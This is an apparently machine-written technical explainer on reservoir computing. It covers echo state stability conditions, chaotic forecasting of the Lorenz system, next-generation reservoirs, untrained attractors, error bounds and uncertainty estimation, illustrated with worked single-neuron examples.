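new state = 0.8 × old state + input

After a while, the state is 5/9 whenever the latest input was 1, and −5/9 whenever it was −1. The next input always has the opposite sign, so the regression (with α = 0) gives a readout weight of −1.8, because −1.8 × 5/9 = −1. The developer now disconnects the data and uses each forecast as the next input. The equation becomes

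new state = 0.8 × old state − 1.8 × old state = −old state

The state keeps alternating between 5/9 and −5/9, and the network continues the series without any further data.

A harder and very common test is the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model from 1963. It follows three quantities, x, y and z:

rate of change of x = 10(y − x)

rate of change of y = x(28 − z) − y

rate of change of z = xy − 8z/3

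The system is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Its *Lyapunov time*, the time a small error typically takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, is 1.1 time units. Yet its path always stays near a shape like a pair of wings. This shape is an *attractor*, a pattern of behaviour that a dynamical system settles into.

*Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) describes the usual forecasting procedure. For the Lorenz system, it works as follows:

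1. The program sets every neuron to zero and feeds in the first part of the recorded x, y and z values. It discards the states from this warm-up period.
2. It feeds in the rest of the training data and records the state at each step.
3. It fits the readout so that each state gives the next values of x, y and z.
4. It disconnects the data and feeds each forecast back in as the next input.

Researchers then judge the reservoir by how long its forecast stays close to the true path, and by whether the forecast still traces out the right pair of wings after it has left that path. A reservoir can do well on the second test without predicting any particular moment correctly, much as a climate model can describe typical winters without predicting the weather on a given day.

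### Forgetting the starting state

The warm-up works only if the effect of starting the reservoir at zero fades. This happens if the reservoir has the *echo state property*, which means that its state comes to depend only on its past inputs.

For one neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.8, this is easy to prove. Suppose two copies of the neuron start in different states and then receive the same inputs:

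new state = tanh(0.8 × old state + input)

Multiplying by 0.8 shrinks the gap between the copies to 80% of its size, and adding the same input to both leaves the gap unchanged. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so applying it can't widen the gap. After 20 steps, the gap is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its original size, for any sequence of inputs.

If the recurrent weight is 1.2, the neuron may never forget its starting state. With no input, it settles at about 0.66 if it starts above zero and about −0.66 if it starts below. A weight slightly below 1, such as 0.99, guarantees forgetting, but up to 82% of the initial gap between two states can remain after 20 steps. Slow forgetting can be useful, because a neuron that forgets its starting state quickly also forgets its inputs quickly.

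Miao, Narayanan and Li (2021), in *Interpretable Design of Reservoir Computing Networks using Realization Theory*, give the corresponding condition for many neurons. A tanh reservoir has the echo state property if the norm of A is below 1. The norm is the largest factor by which multiplying by A once can lengthen the gap between two states, so the proof is the same as for one neuron.

### Why the spectral radius is not a guarantee

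Developers usually adjust a different number, the *spectral radius*. It is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, and it determines whether a gap that is repeatedly multiplied by A grows or shrinks in the long run. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw the weights at random and then rescale them all to give the spectral radius a chosen value. A common rule of thumb is to keep this value below 1.

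This rule is less strict than the condition on the norm. In a large matrix of independent random weights that average zero, the norm is about twice the spectral radius, so a reservoir with a spectral radius of 0.9 typically has a norm of about 1.8. The proof does not apply to such a reservoir, although the reservoir may still forget its starting state.

A reservoir can also obey the rule and fail to forget. Take two neurons that receive constant inputs of −2 and −5:

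new first = tanh(2 × first − 2 × second − 2)

new second = tanh(2 × first − 2 × second − 5)

The spectral radius is zero, the lowest possible value. Multiplying any gap by these weights twice reduces it to nothing, because the first multiplication makes both of its numbers equal and the second subtracts one from the other. But the state the neurons settle in depends on where they start:

| Starting state | Final state |
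|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.96 and −1.00 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.92 and −0.88 |

The spectral radius describes A without the tanh. Here the inputs move the two neurons to parts of the tanh curve with different slopes, so their effects no longer cancel. The norm of A is 4, so the stricter condition correctly gives no guarantee.

Shirin and colleagues argue more generally that a reservoir needs nonlinear neurons to work well, so a linear analysis around one resting point can't establish that it is stable. In one example, with two neurons of a different type and no input, they proved that the reservoir returns to its resting point from any state within a distance of 1. From some states further away, it settled elsewhere. Their proof is more useful than a rule of thumb because it guarantees stability within a known region, although the full stable region may be larger.

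### How a reservoir copies an attractor

The echo state property also helps to explain why a reservoir can reproduce the Lorenz attractor. The present state of the Lorenz system determines its past, because its equations can be run backwards in time. That past determines the reservoir's inputs, and after the warm-up those inputs determine the reservoir's state. Each Lorenz state therefore corresponds to one reservoir state. Researchers call this *generalised synchronisation*, which means that the state of a driven system becomes a function of the state of the system driving it.

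If different Lorenz states also produce different reservoir states, the reservoir traces out a distorted copy of the wings in its own, much larger state space. The readout only has to convert each point of the copy into the next values of x, y and z. When the forecasts are accurate, feeding them back gives the reservoir almost the same inputs as the real data would, so its state continues along the copy.

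The one-neuron forecaster does this on a small scale. Its state is 5/9 or −5/9, depending on which input came last, and the readout converts that state into a prediction of the next input.

*Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) reports that checking for generalised synchronisation may help developers identify good random weights, but that there were no known design rules for obtaining it. A norm below 1 forces the reservoir's state to become a function of the Lorenz state, but it doesn't ensure that this function keeps different Lorenz states distinct or that a linear readout can translate the result.

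Miao and colleagues use a theorem by Floris Takens to explain why a reservoir can succeed even when it receives only one of the system's quantities, such as x. For almost any smooth system with m dimensions, 2m + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to identify the system's state. A reservoir that retains seven readings from a three-dimensional system therefore has the information it needs. The theorem guarantees that a rule for the next reading exists, but not that a few hundred random neurons can approximate it well.

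Synchronisation also describes only the period in which real data drive the reservoir. Once the forecasts replace the data, the equation for the state becomes

new state = tanh((A + W × V) × old state + b)

The readout weights now act inside the loop, so a proof about A is no longer enough to establish how the network behaves. In the one-neuron forecaster, an error in the state shrinks by a fifth at every step while the network is receiving data. After the switch, each new state is the negative of the old one, so the error stays the same size.

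### Where the randomness goes

Bollt (2020), in *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?*, found it surprising that a network with random internal weights could forecast at all, and asked "where does the randomness go?" To find an exact answer, he removed the tanh. In the one-neuron forecaster, the state is then a weighted sum of all past inputs:

state = latest input + 0.8 × previous input + 0.64 × the one before + …

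An *autoregression* forecasts a quantity as a weighted sum of past values, a method that economists and statisticians have studied for decades. A *vector autoregression* does this for several quantities together. Bollt showed that every reservoir with linear neurons and a linear readout is equivalent to a vector autoregression.

With one neuron, the random weight fixes the pattern 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and training can only rescale it. A second neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5 adds the pattern 1, 0.5, 0.25. The readout can now subtract the second pattern from the first to get 0, 0.3, 0.39, which gives the latest input no weight. More neurons provide more patterns to combine. Different random weights would provide different patterns, but a large enough set of patterns can usually produce much the same forecast.

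The fully linear version made reasonable forecasts only for a short time. It can't reproduce the Lorenz attractor, because a linear system that runs on its own can fade, grow or oscillate regularly, but can't be chaotic. Bollt therefore added the squares of the states to the readout. Squaring a state multiplies past inputs together:

(latest + 0.8 × previous)² = latest² + 1.6 × latest × previous + 0.64 × previous²

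The result is a nonlinear vector autoregression, and its forecasts were much better. Even after the forecasts left the true path, they seemed to resemble the original system more closely.

Bollt offers this only as a partial explanation of ordinary reservoirs, because his equivalence requires linear neurons and most reservoirs use tanh ones. Other mathematicians have proved that both kinds can approximate a very wide range of systems. That makes them similar in power, but it doesn't prove that a particular tanh reservoir forecasts the way Bollt describes.

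### Dropping the random network

If a reservoir with linear neurons only provides weighted sums of past inputs, a developer can leave it out and give the past inputs directly to the readout. Gauthier and colleagues call this *next-generation reservoir computing*. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) points out that an ordinary reservoir stores the past implicitly in its state, while the next-generation version keeps an explicit list of recent inputs.

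For the Lorenz system, Gauthier and colleagues used 28 quantities: a constant, the six latest readings (two each of x, y and z), and the 21 products of pairs of these readings, including squares. A ridge regression then found the weights that best predicted the next change in x, y and z. Training used 400 data points and took less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core. The forecast stayed accurate for about five Lyapunov times, comparable to a well-tuned reservoir with hundreds or thousands of neurons. The warm-up took two data points, whereas an ordinary reservoir can need 1,000 to 100,000 for the same task.

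The most complicated terms in the Lorenz equations are products of two quantities, so the test suited the method. But the method did about as well on an electronic circuit whose equations don't have this form. For that task, the developers' knowledge of the system partly replaced the random network, because Gauthier and colleagues used products of three readings instead of two after noticing that the circuit's attractor was symmetrical.

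Listing every product becomes impractical for larger systems. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes that the number of quantities can grow rapidly. Two readings of each of 100 variables would give 20,301 quantities with products of two included, and more than 1.3 million with products of three added.

This version is much easier to interpret than a random reservoir because each weight belongs to a known term, such as the product of x and y. But the weights don't reveal the Lorenz equations. Many of the large weights belong to terms that aren't in the equations, because the equations give the rate of change at an instant, while the network predicts the change over a whole time step. *‘Next Generation’ Reservoir Computing* (2022) compares the method with SINDy, an algorithm that uses a similar list of terms but fits them to the rates of change, which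 suits someone looking for the equations.

### What the reservoir contributes

Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Black Box of Reservoir Computing*, examined ordinary reservoirs by simplifying them until they failed. They started with 50 tanh neurons and tested which parts each of four tasks required:

| Task | Are connections between neurons needed? | Are nonlinear neurons needed? |
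|---|---|---|
| Recall inputs from five steps earlier | Yes | No, linear neurons did best |
| Classify points on a patchwork of squares | No | Yes |
| Predict the next row of a cellular automaton | Yes | Yes |
| Produce one of three memorised sequences | Yes, at least weak ones | To some degree |

In the patchwork task, the network received the two coordinates of a point and had to output the colour of the square around it. It was right 96.5% of the time even with no connections between the neurons. Connections weren't needed because the network produced its output as soon as the point arrived, before the neurons could have affected one another. The readout reached this accuracy using only 50 random tanh curves.

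The memorised sequences are a better example of a result that comes mostly from the readout. Suppose a reservoir with 50 neurons has to produce ten given numbers in a row. Each number gives one equation for the 50 readout weights, and ten equations with 50 unknowns have an exact solution as long as the ten states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The states need not resemble the sequence, because all the information about it is in the readout. The reservoir only has to go through linearly independent states in a repeatable order.

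In the cellular automaton task, the network had to work out how a row of ten cells, each on or off, changes under a fixed rule. The standard reservoir got the whole row right 37% of the time. A reservoir with 100 neurons did so 87% of the time, and one with 200 was always right. A reservoir with linear neurons failed completely.

These results help settle a disagreement about tuning. Developers often hear that a reservoir works best close to the point where its activity becomes chaotic. te Vrugt reports that Jaeger has called this advice a "myth" that is neither well defined nor confirmed by evidence. In Metzner and colleagues' experiments, the best connection strength depended on the task. Recall worked best with connections far too weak for chaos, while the memorised sequences worked best near the strength where irregular activity began. Both got much worse with very strong connections.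 Metzner and colleagues conclude that memory and nonlinear processing can be divided differently between the input weights, the reservoir and the readout, so no single account of what the reservoir does fits every task.

### Simple training, unreadable neurons

Some researchers use post-hoc methods to explain reservoir computers, as others do with deep networks. In *On the post-hoc explainability of deep echo state networks*, Barredo Arrieta, Gil-Lopez and colleagues (2022) consider echo state networks black boxes despite their simple training, especially those with several reservoirs stacked in layers. They propose three methods. The first measures how a reservoir's size affects how much of the past it can store. The second displays the recurring patterns over time that the model has learned. The third removes individual pixels from an image or video and records how the classification changes.

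Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that these methods can reveal problems such as hidden bias in the data. The pixel method probably shares a weakness of SHAP, because its results can depend on what replaces a missing pixel.

Such a network still needs explaining, even though a single formula gives every trained weight. A readout weight of 2 on neuron 212, for example, has no obvious meaning, because that neuron's state is a random mixture of past inputs. A reservoir is close to a real example of Søgaard's imaginary network that got its weights by chance. Nobody trained its internal weights, so training can't be what makes them hard to interpret.

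Explaining what the random network contributes took much longer than inventing it. In 2020, 19 years after Jaeger introduced echo state networks, Bollt wrote that the question of why they work was still unanswered. Jalan and colleagues list several approaches researchers have taken since, including information theory, approximation theorems, autoregression and dynamical systems.

Training also remains partly opaque in practice. A developer can calculate the best readout for a given reservoir exactly, but usually has to try the reservoir to find out whether it works well. Gauthier and colleagues observe that many random matrices work well but others don't, and that developers have little guidance for telling them apart. Jalan and colleagues add that performance can depend heavily on settings such as the spectral radius, which are often hard to choose.

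## How reservoir computers fail and what can be bounded

A reservoir computer makes long forecasts by using its own outputs as its next inputs. If the system is chaotic, the forecast eventually diverges from the system's true path, and mathematicians can estimate when this will happen. The network may also settle into behaviour the real system never shows, which is much harder to foresee or rule out.

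### Errors that grow exponentially

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow in a dynamical system. In a chaotic system it is positive, and after a time t an initial error e₀ has typically grown to

error ≈ e₀ × e^(λt)

For the Lorenz system, λ is about 0.906, so the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is about 1.1 time units. An error of one millionth grows to size 1 after about 15 time units. Making the starting measurement a thousand times more precise delays this by only about 7.6 units. This limit applies even to a forecaster that uses the exact Lorenz equations.

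A trained network also adds a small error of its own at every step. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, a 2026 paper on models like next-generation reservoir computers, shows how these errors combine with the initial one. If errors grow by a factor L at each step and the readout adds at most ε each time, the error after n steps is at most

Lⁿ × e₀ + ε × (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

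With 40 steps per time unit, L is about 1.023 for the Lorenz system. A readout error of one millionth per step then has the same effect as an initial error about 44 times larger. If we call a forecast good while its error is below 0.1, this readout error alone limits a good forecast to about 8.5 time units, whereas an initial error of one millionth alone would limit it to 12.7 time units.

A *forecast horizon* is how long a forecast stays accurate. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) measures it in Lyapunov times, until the error in any coordinate exceeds that coordinate's standard deviation. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* estimates that, with a tolerance of about 0.1 and no error in the initial state, the horizon grows from almost zero to about ten Lyapunov times as the training error falls from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷.

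A forecast may still trace out the right attractor after the horizon. *Forecasting Using Reservoir Computing* (2021) suggests checking this by running the trained reservoir on its own and comparing its Lyapunov exponents with those of the data. A mismatch reveals a fault, but a match is weaker evidence that the attractor is right, because different attractors can have the same exponents and the calculation covers only the attractor that the reservoir reached from the chosen starting state.

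### Which magnet will stop the pendulum?

Some systems have several attractors, each with its own *basin*, the set of starting points that lead to it. In *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, Zhang and Cornelius (2022) tested whether reservoir computers can predict which attractor a system will reach. They simulated a pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets until friction brings it to rest at one of them. The bob moves erratically at first, so a tiny change in its release point can change where it stops.

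They made the test as easy as possible for standard reservoirs by training 100 of them on a single swing and testing whether they could reproduce it. The forecasts were poor unless real data drove the reservoir for about 6 time units first. Shortly after that, the bob no longer had enough energy to escape its magnet, so a developer with enough data for the warm-up would hardly need the forecast. Other release points gave the same pattern, and doubling the reservoir from 300 to 600 neurons did not help.

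Next-generation reservoir computers need only a few readings to start, but their success depended on the terms that Zhang and Cornelius gave them:

| Terms available to the readout | Release points matched to the right magnet |
|---|---|
| 1,000 general-purpose functions shaped like the magnetic force | 53.4% |
| The exact force terms | 98.6% |
| The exact terms, with magnet positions wrong by about 1% | Below 50% |

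Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When the readout used products of readings instead, most forecasts diverged to infinity in one typical test, and products of up to five readings helped only close to the magnets. With the exact terms, the regression only has to find the right coefficients, and the network can then imitate a standard numerical method for solving the equations.

Training error did little to predict these failures. The network with 1,000 general-purpose functions had a typical one-step error of only 0.0005. Networks of every type, including those with the exact terms, sometimes predicted the wrong magnet even for swings in their training data. Small errors can build up during a forecast, but not during training, because each training prediction starts from real readings.

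### Predicting a basin without training on it

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained more encouraging results with standard reservoirs. One of their test cases was the Duffing system, which has a position x and a velocity y:

rate of change of x = y

rate of change of y = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5y

The system behaves like a ball that rolls with friction between two valleys and comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. Norton and colleagues trained reservoirs of 75 neurons on the positions from ten trajectories, all of which ended at −3.16. After ten readings from a new trajectory, the reservoirs could usually predict where it would end, even when it ended at 3.16.

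Training on one basin worked only if the training trajectories started far enough from the resting points. Norton and colleagues drew the starting position and velocity at random between −w and w. When w was at least about 7, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. When w was 4, the reservoir missed the resting point at x = 3.16, and trajectories that should have ended there went to a *spurious attractor* near x = 1.11, where the real system has no resting point.

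The equations may provide part of the explanation. A ball released from rest at x = 7 rolls through the right-hand valley, climbs out and comes to rest in the left-hand one. A trajectory from the left-hand basin can therefore contain information about motion on the right, and the reservoir has received such data without ever receiving a trajectory that ends there. Norton and colleagues also suggest that ridge regression may favour simple rules that hold more widely because it keeps the readout weights small. They haven't proved this, and motion in one region does not generally determine motion in another.

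They also tried the magnetic pendulum, using 2,500 neurons and 100 training swings that all ended at the same magnet. After 100 readings, the reservoir predicted the right magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for choosing the magnet nearest to the bob then. Only 9 of 90,000 forecasts went to a spurious attractor. So a standard reservoir can make useful predictions before the outcome is obvious. This reservoir was also much larger than Zhang and Cornelius's and was trained on far more swings, so comparing the two doesn't show which change mattered.

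### Attractors that nobody trained

O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025), in *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, studied *untrained attractors*. These are attractors that were absent from the training data and did not develop from a trained one through changes in the reservoir's settings. A single neuron is enough to produce one:

new state = tanh(0.5 × old state + input)

Suppose the training signal is always 0.46. The state settles at 0.66, and the regression gives a readout weight of 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.46. When the output replaces the input, the equation becomes

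new state = tanh(0.5 × old state + 0.7 × old state) = tanh(1.2 × old state)

The network correctly produces 0.46 whenever it starts above zero, but whenever it starts below zero, it settles at −0.66 and produces −0.46, a value that never appeared in training. O'Hagan and colleagues prevent such mirror images by adding the squares of the states to the readout, but other untrained attractors can still appear.

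In one study, researchers trained 50 reservoirs with different random connections on the Lorenz system, then ran each from 100 random starting states. Some reservoirs produced only a good or poor copy of the Lorenz attractor. Others produced only untrained attractors, meaning ones that were not in the training data, or a copy of the Lorenz attractor alongside one or more untrained ones. How often each outcome occurred depended on the spectral radius, and reservoirs with the same settings could behave differently because of their random connections. A developer who tests only one starting state can therefore miss an untrained attractor that appears from another.

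O'Hagan and colleagues explain these attractors by the limits that tanh sets on the reservoir's state. A reservoir that fails to reproduce its target can't diverge to infinity, so it must follow some other bounded path. The pendulum forecasts that diverged were obviously wrong, but a regular oscillation in the wrong place may look plausible.

They conclude that untrained attractors are an intrinsic feature of learning systems with bounded states. This seems too strong, because bounded states guarantee only that the network will have some long-run behaviour, and that behaviour may be what the developer wanted.

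### Reliable recall from tangled basins

Even a network with no untrained attractors can be hard to predict. Kong and Lai (2026), in *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, trained reservoirs to store several repeating patterns as separate attractors. They started a reservoir that stored six patterns from each of 1,200 random states, and it always settled into one of the six. But the basins were so intertwined that a tiny change in the starting state could change which pattern it settled into.

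To measure this, they moved starting states by a small distance ε and counted the fraction f whose final pattern changed. The two are related by

f ∝ ε^α

where α is called the *uncertainty exponent*. If a smooth line separates two basins on a flat slice through the state space, α is 1, and making the starting state ten times more precise leaves a tenth as many doubtful cases. Kong and Lai found an α of 0.086 with six patterns and 0.018 with ten. At these values, a 100,000-fold improvement in precision reduces the doubtful cases by only about 63% and 19%.

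These basins are called *riddled-like* because, in most places, points that lead to one pattern lie extremely close to points that lead to others. Each basin also has a more solid region around its attractor, called the head, where small disturbances do not change the final pattern.

Recall was nevertheless reliable when a short section of the desired pattern drove the reservoir first. This cue makes the reservoir forget its starting state, as in an ordinary warm-up, and brings it into the head. The length of cue required is about

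(1/s) × ln(d/r)

where s is the rate at which the cue shrinks the distance to the right state, d is the typical starting distance and r is the radius of the head. In a reservoir with 600 neurons, d is about 20. If s is 0.5 per step and r is 0.2, the cue needs about 9 steps, and halving the radius adds only 1.4.

Kong and Lai measured s and r separately and used them to predict the cue length at which 90% of random starts succeed. The predictions were off by only 0.65 steps on average, but they are empirical estimates rather than guarantees because r comes from sampled disturbances. They also assume that the cue comes from the stored pattern. The pendulum's warm-up came from motion before the bob had settled, so it could not bring the reservoir directly to the right attractor.

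A reservoir computer can store several patterns and still fail to select the right one. In *Storage and selection of multiple chaotic attractors in minimal reservoir computers*, Martinuzzi and Kantz (2026) tested ten simple reservoir designs with regular instead of random connections on 28 pairs of chaotic systems. The reservoirs could often reproduce both systems in parallel but typically failed to switch between them when an external signal indicated which one to produce.

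### Stability with and without real data

If the norm of a reservoir's internal weights is below 1, the reservoir is guaranteed to forget its starting state, which is called the echo state property, but only while outside data drive it. The neuron with the untrained attractor meets this condition, with an internal weight of 0.5, but has two attractors once its output replaces the data.

In *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni (2021) argues that requiring the echo state property to hold for every input in a range is too strict. He proves that strong enough inputs can force a network into a single response even if weaker ones allow several. For example, a neuron with an internal weight of 1.2 has two stable states under a constant input of 0.01, but only one, near 0.97, under an input of 1. Developers can therefore use less restrictive conditions,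 but they need to know something about the inputs the network will receive.

The usual test for a network that runs on its own is whether small disturbances around a resting point die out. As Jalan and colleagues explain, the point is stable if every eigenvalue of the *Jacobian*, the table of slopes that relates each new state to each old one, is below 1 in size. For the neuron with feedback, the only slope is 1.2 × (1 − state²). This slope is 0.68 at the resting points 0.66 and −0.66, so both are stable, and 1.2 at zero, so zero is unstable. The test is exact for very small disturbances, but it doesn't give the size of the basin or show which attractor is the right one.

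### Bounds on forecast errors

Grigoryeva, Louw and Ortega (2024), in *Forecasting causal dynamics with universal reservoirs*, proved a bound on how fast a forecast can go wrong. They assume that, when real data drive the network, its prediction of the next value is never wrong by more than ε. They also require the network's equations to be sufficiently smooth. Up to a certain number of steps, the forecast error after t steps is then at most

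ε × (1 + C × e^((λ + δ)t))

Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent per step of the trained network running on its own, if that exponent is positive. The margin δ can be small, and C depends on the network and its starting state. A developer can calculate λ from the trained network without knowing the equations of the real system.

The weak point is C, because the theorem proves that a suitable value exists but doesn't show how to calculate it. Grigoryeva and colleagues therefore estimate part of it numerically, and the bound describes the error's growth rate better than its size. Reducing ε may not extend the forecast, because a network that fits the data more closely may behave more irregularly and have a larger λ.

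They also give a bound whose growth factor is easy to calculate. For a tanh reservoir, the factor per step is the norm of the internal weights plus the product of the norms of the input and readout weights. The bound is usually far too pessimistic. If the first term is 0.9 and the product is 2, the factor is 2.9 per step, and the bound grows by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁸ over 40 steps, while real errors in the Lorenz system grow by a factor of about 2.5 over the same period.

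If the growth factor is below 1, the forecast error stays bounded. For example, if the factor's two parts are 0.5 and 0.4, the error never exceeds 5ε. But when such a network runs on its own, it always settles at the same resting point, whatever state it starts in, so it can't reproduce a chaotic system or one with several attractors.

*A KKL Observer Perspective on Reservoir Computing* (2026) separates a reservoir computer's error into a part caused by a wrong initial state and a part caused by an imperfect readout. The bound on the total error grows exponentially with time. A longer warm-up can reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires a better readout.

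*Risk bounds* limit a different error, the gap between a network's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data from the same source. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega derived such bounds in *Risk bounds for reservoir computing* (2019). The bounds hold even when successive data points depend on one another, as in a time series, provided that independent random shocks generate the data and the loss does not change too abruptly. Each bound covers every reservoir in a chosen class, including the worst, so it is likely to be loose for any particular one.

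A tight risk bound would still guarantee little about a long forecast, because it applies to predictions made from real inputs. In the pendulum experiments, networks with tiny one-step errors often predicted the wrong magnet.

### Estimating uncertainty

The readout's simple training makes one kind of uncertainty easy to calculate. A *Bayesian readout* treats the readout weights as uncertain. If the errors in the training data are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the weights also follow a bell curve before training, the variance of a prediction from the state r is

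σ² × (1 + rᵀ (R Rᵀ + αI)⁻¹ r)

where R contains the training states and α is the penalty from ridge regression. For a single neuron with training states of 0.2 and 0.4 and an α of 0.05, this becomes σ² × (1 + r²/0.25). The standard deviation is 1.17σ at a state of 0.3, close to the training data, and 2.24σ at a state of 1.

The calculation is exact under these assumptions, but one of them is that a linear readout is correct everywhere. Tanh keeps the neuron's state from exceeding 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 2.24σ for any input, and an input of 1,000 gets almost the same uncertainty as an input of 10. The formula covers a single prediction, so for a longer forecast a program has to draw many sets of readout weights and run the network with each.

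Training an ensemble of reservoirs with different random connections takes little computation, because each member needs only one regression. Disagreement between members could reveal an untrained attractor that only some of them have, but they may all share one. For example, if the neuron trained on 0.46 has an internal weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, its readout weight becomes 0.9, and it still produces −0.46 from a negative start. An ensemble of such neurons would all produce this wrong output from a negative start, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

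Even a perfect model can't give a single correct forecast of a noisy system. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Reservoir Computing with Error Correction*, found that an ordinary reservoir's errors quickly accumulated on such systems. They added a second model that learns the distribution of the errors and draws a random error at each step, which produces many possible futures. The combined model reproduced features such as sudden noise-driven jumps between two stable states. The method mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty, and it relies on the errors in use having the same distribution as those in training.

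Conformal prediction could put a range around forecasts, but its standard guarantee assumes exchangeable data, and successive points in a time series are not usually exchangeable. The adaptive version needs the true values soon after each forecast.

A *trust score* measures how similar the reservoir's activity is to its activity in training. Enguita, García and colleagues trained a reservoir of 300 neurons to recognise seven household activities from motion sensors (*Trustworthiness Score for Echo State Networks by Analysis of the Reservoir Dynamics*). They summarised 100 successive states at a time by their five largest *singular values*, which measure the strength of the main patterns in the states, and estimated how common each summary was in training. When the network is in use, a summary that was rare in training gets a low score.

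The method needs no correct answers and no assumption about what kind of change will occur. But Enguita and colleagues chose its four settings by hand, used data from one person and called their results preliminary. They report no error rate or guarantee. A familiar state can also produce a wrong answer. Singular values do not change if every state switches sign, so the one-neuron forecaster's untrained attractor at −0.66 would get the same score as its trained one at 0.66.

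### What carries over to trained networks

The bound by Grigoryeva and colleagues applies to recurrent networks whether or not their internal weights are random, so exponential error growth does not come from leaving the reservoir untrained. A developer who tests only single predictions can misjudge any network that uses its own outputs as inputs. Language models are such networks, since each token they generate becomes part of their input, but nobody has shown that their errors grow at a steady rate like those in the Lorenz system.

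Kong and Lai also found similar heads and intertwined regions in the basins of a recurrent network whose internal connections they had trained. Their formula for cue length worked for trained networks as well. They acknowledge that one example does not show how common this geometry is.

The comparison with language models that invent facts is more speculative. O'Hagan and colleagues liken untrained attractors to a chatbot's references to papers that don't exist. Both systems produce an output even when they have no correct one. But an invented reference is a single answer, not a pattern that a network settles into, so the reservoir experiments don't show that the two have the same cause.

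The exact Bayesian formula and the ability to train ensembles with little compute depend much more on the fixed reservoir. In a network with several trained layers, developers have to approximate the Bayesian calculation and fully train every member of an ensemble.

The researchers in these experiments also know the equations of the Lorenz and Duffing systems, so they can tell that a resting point at 1.11 is false. A developer who trains a network on measurements from a poorly understood system may not recognise an untrained attractor even after finding it.
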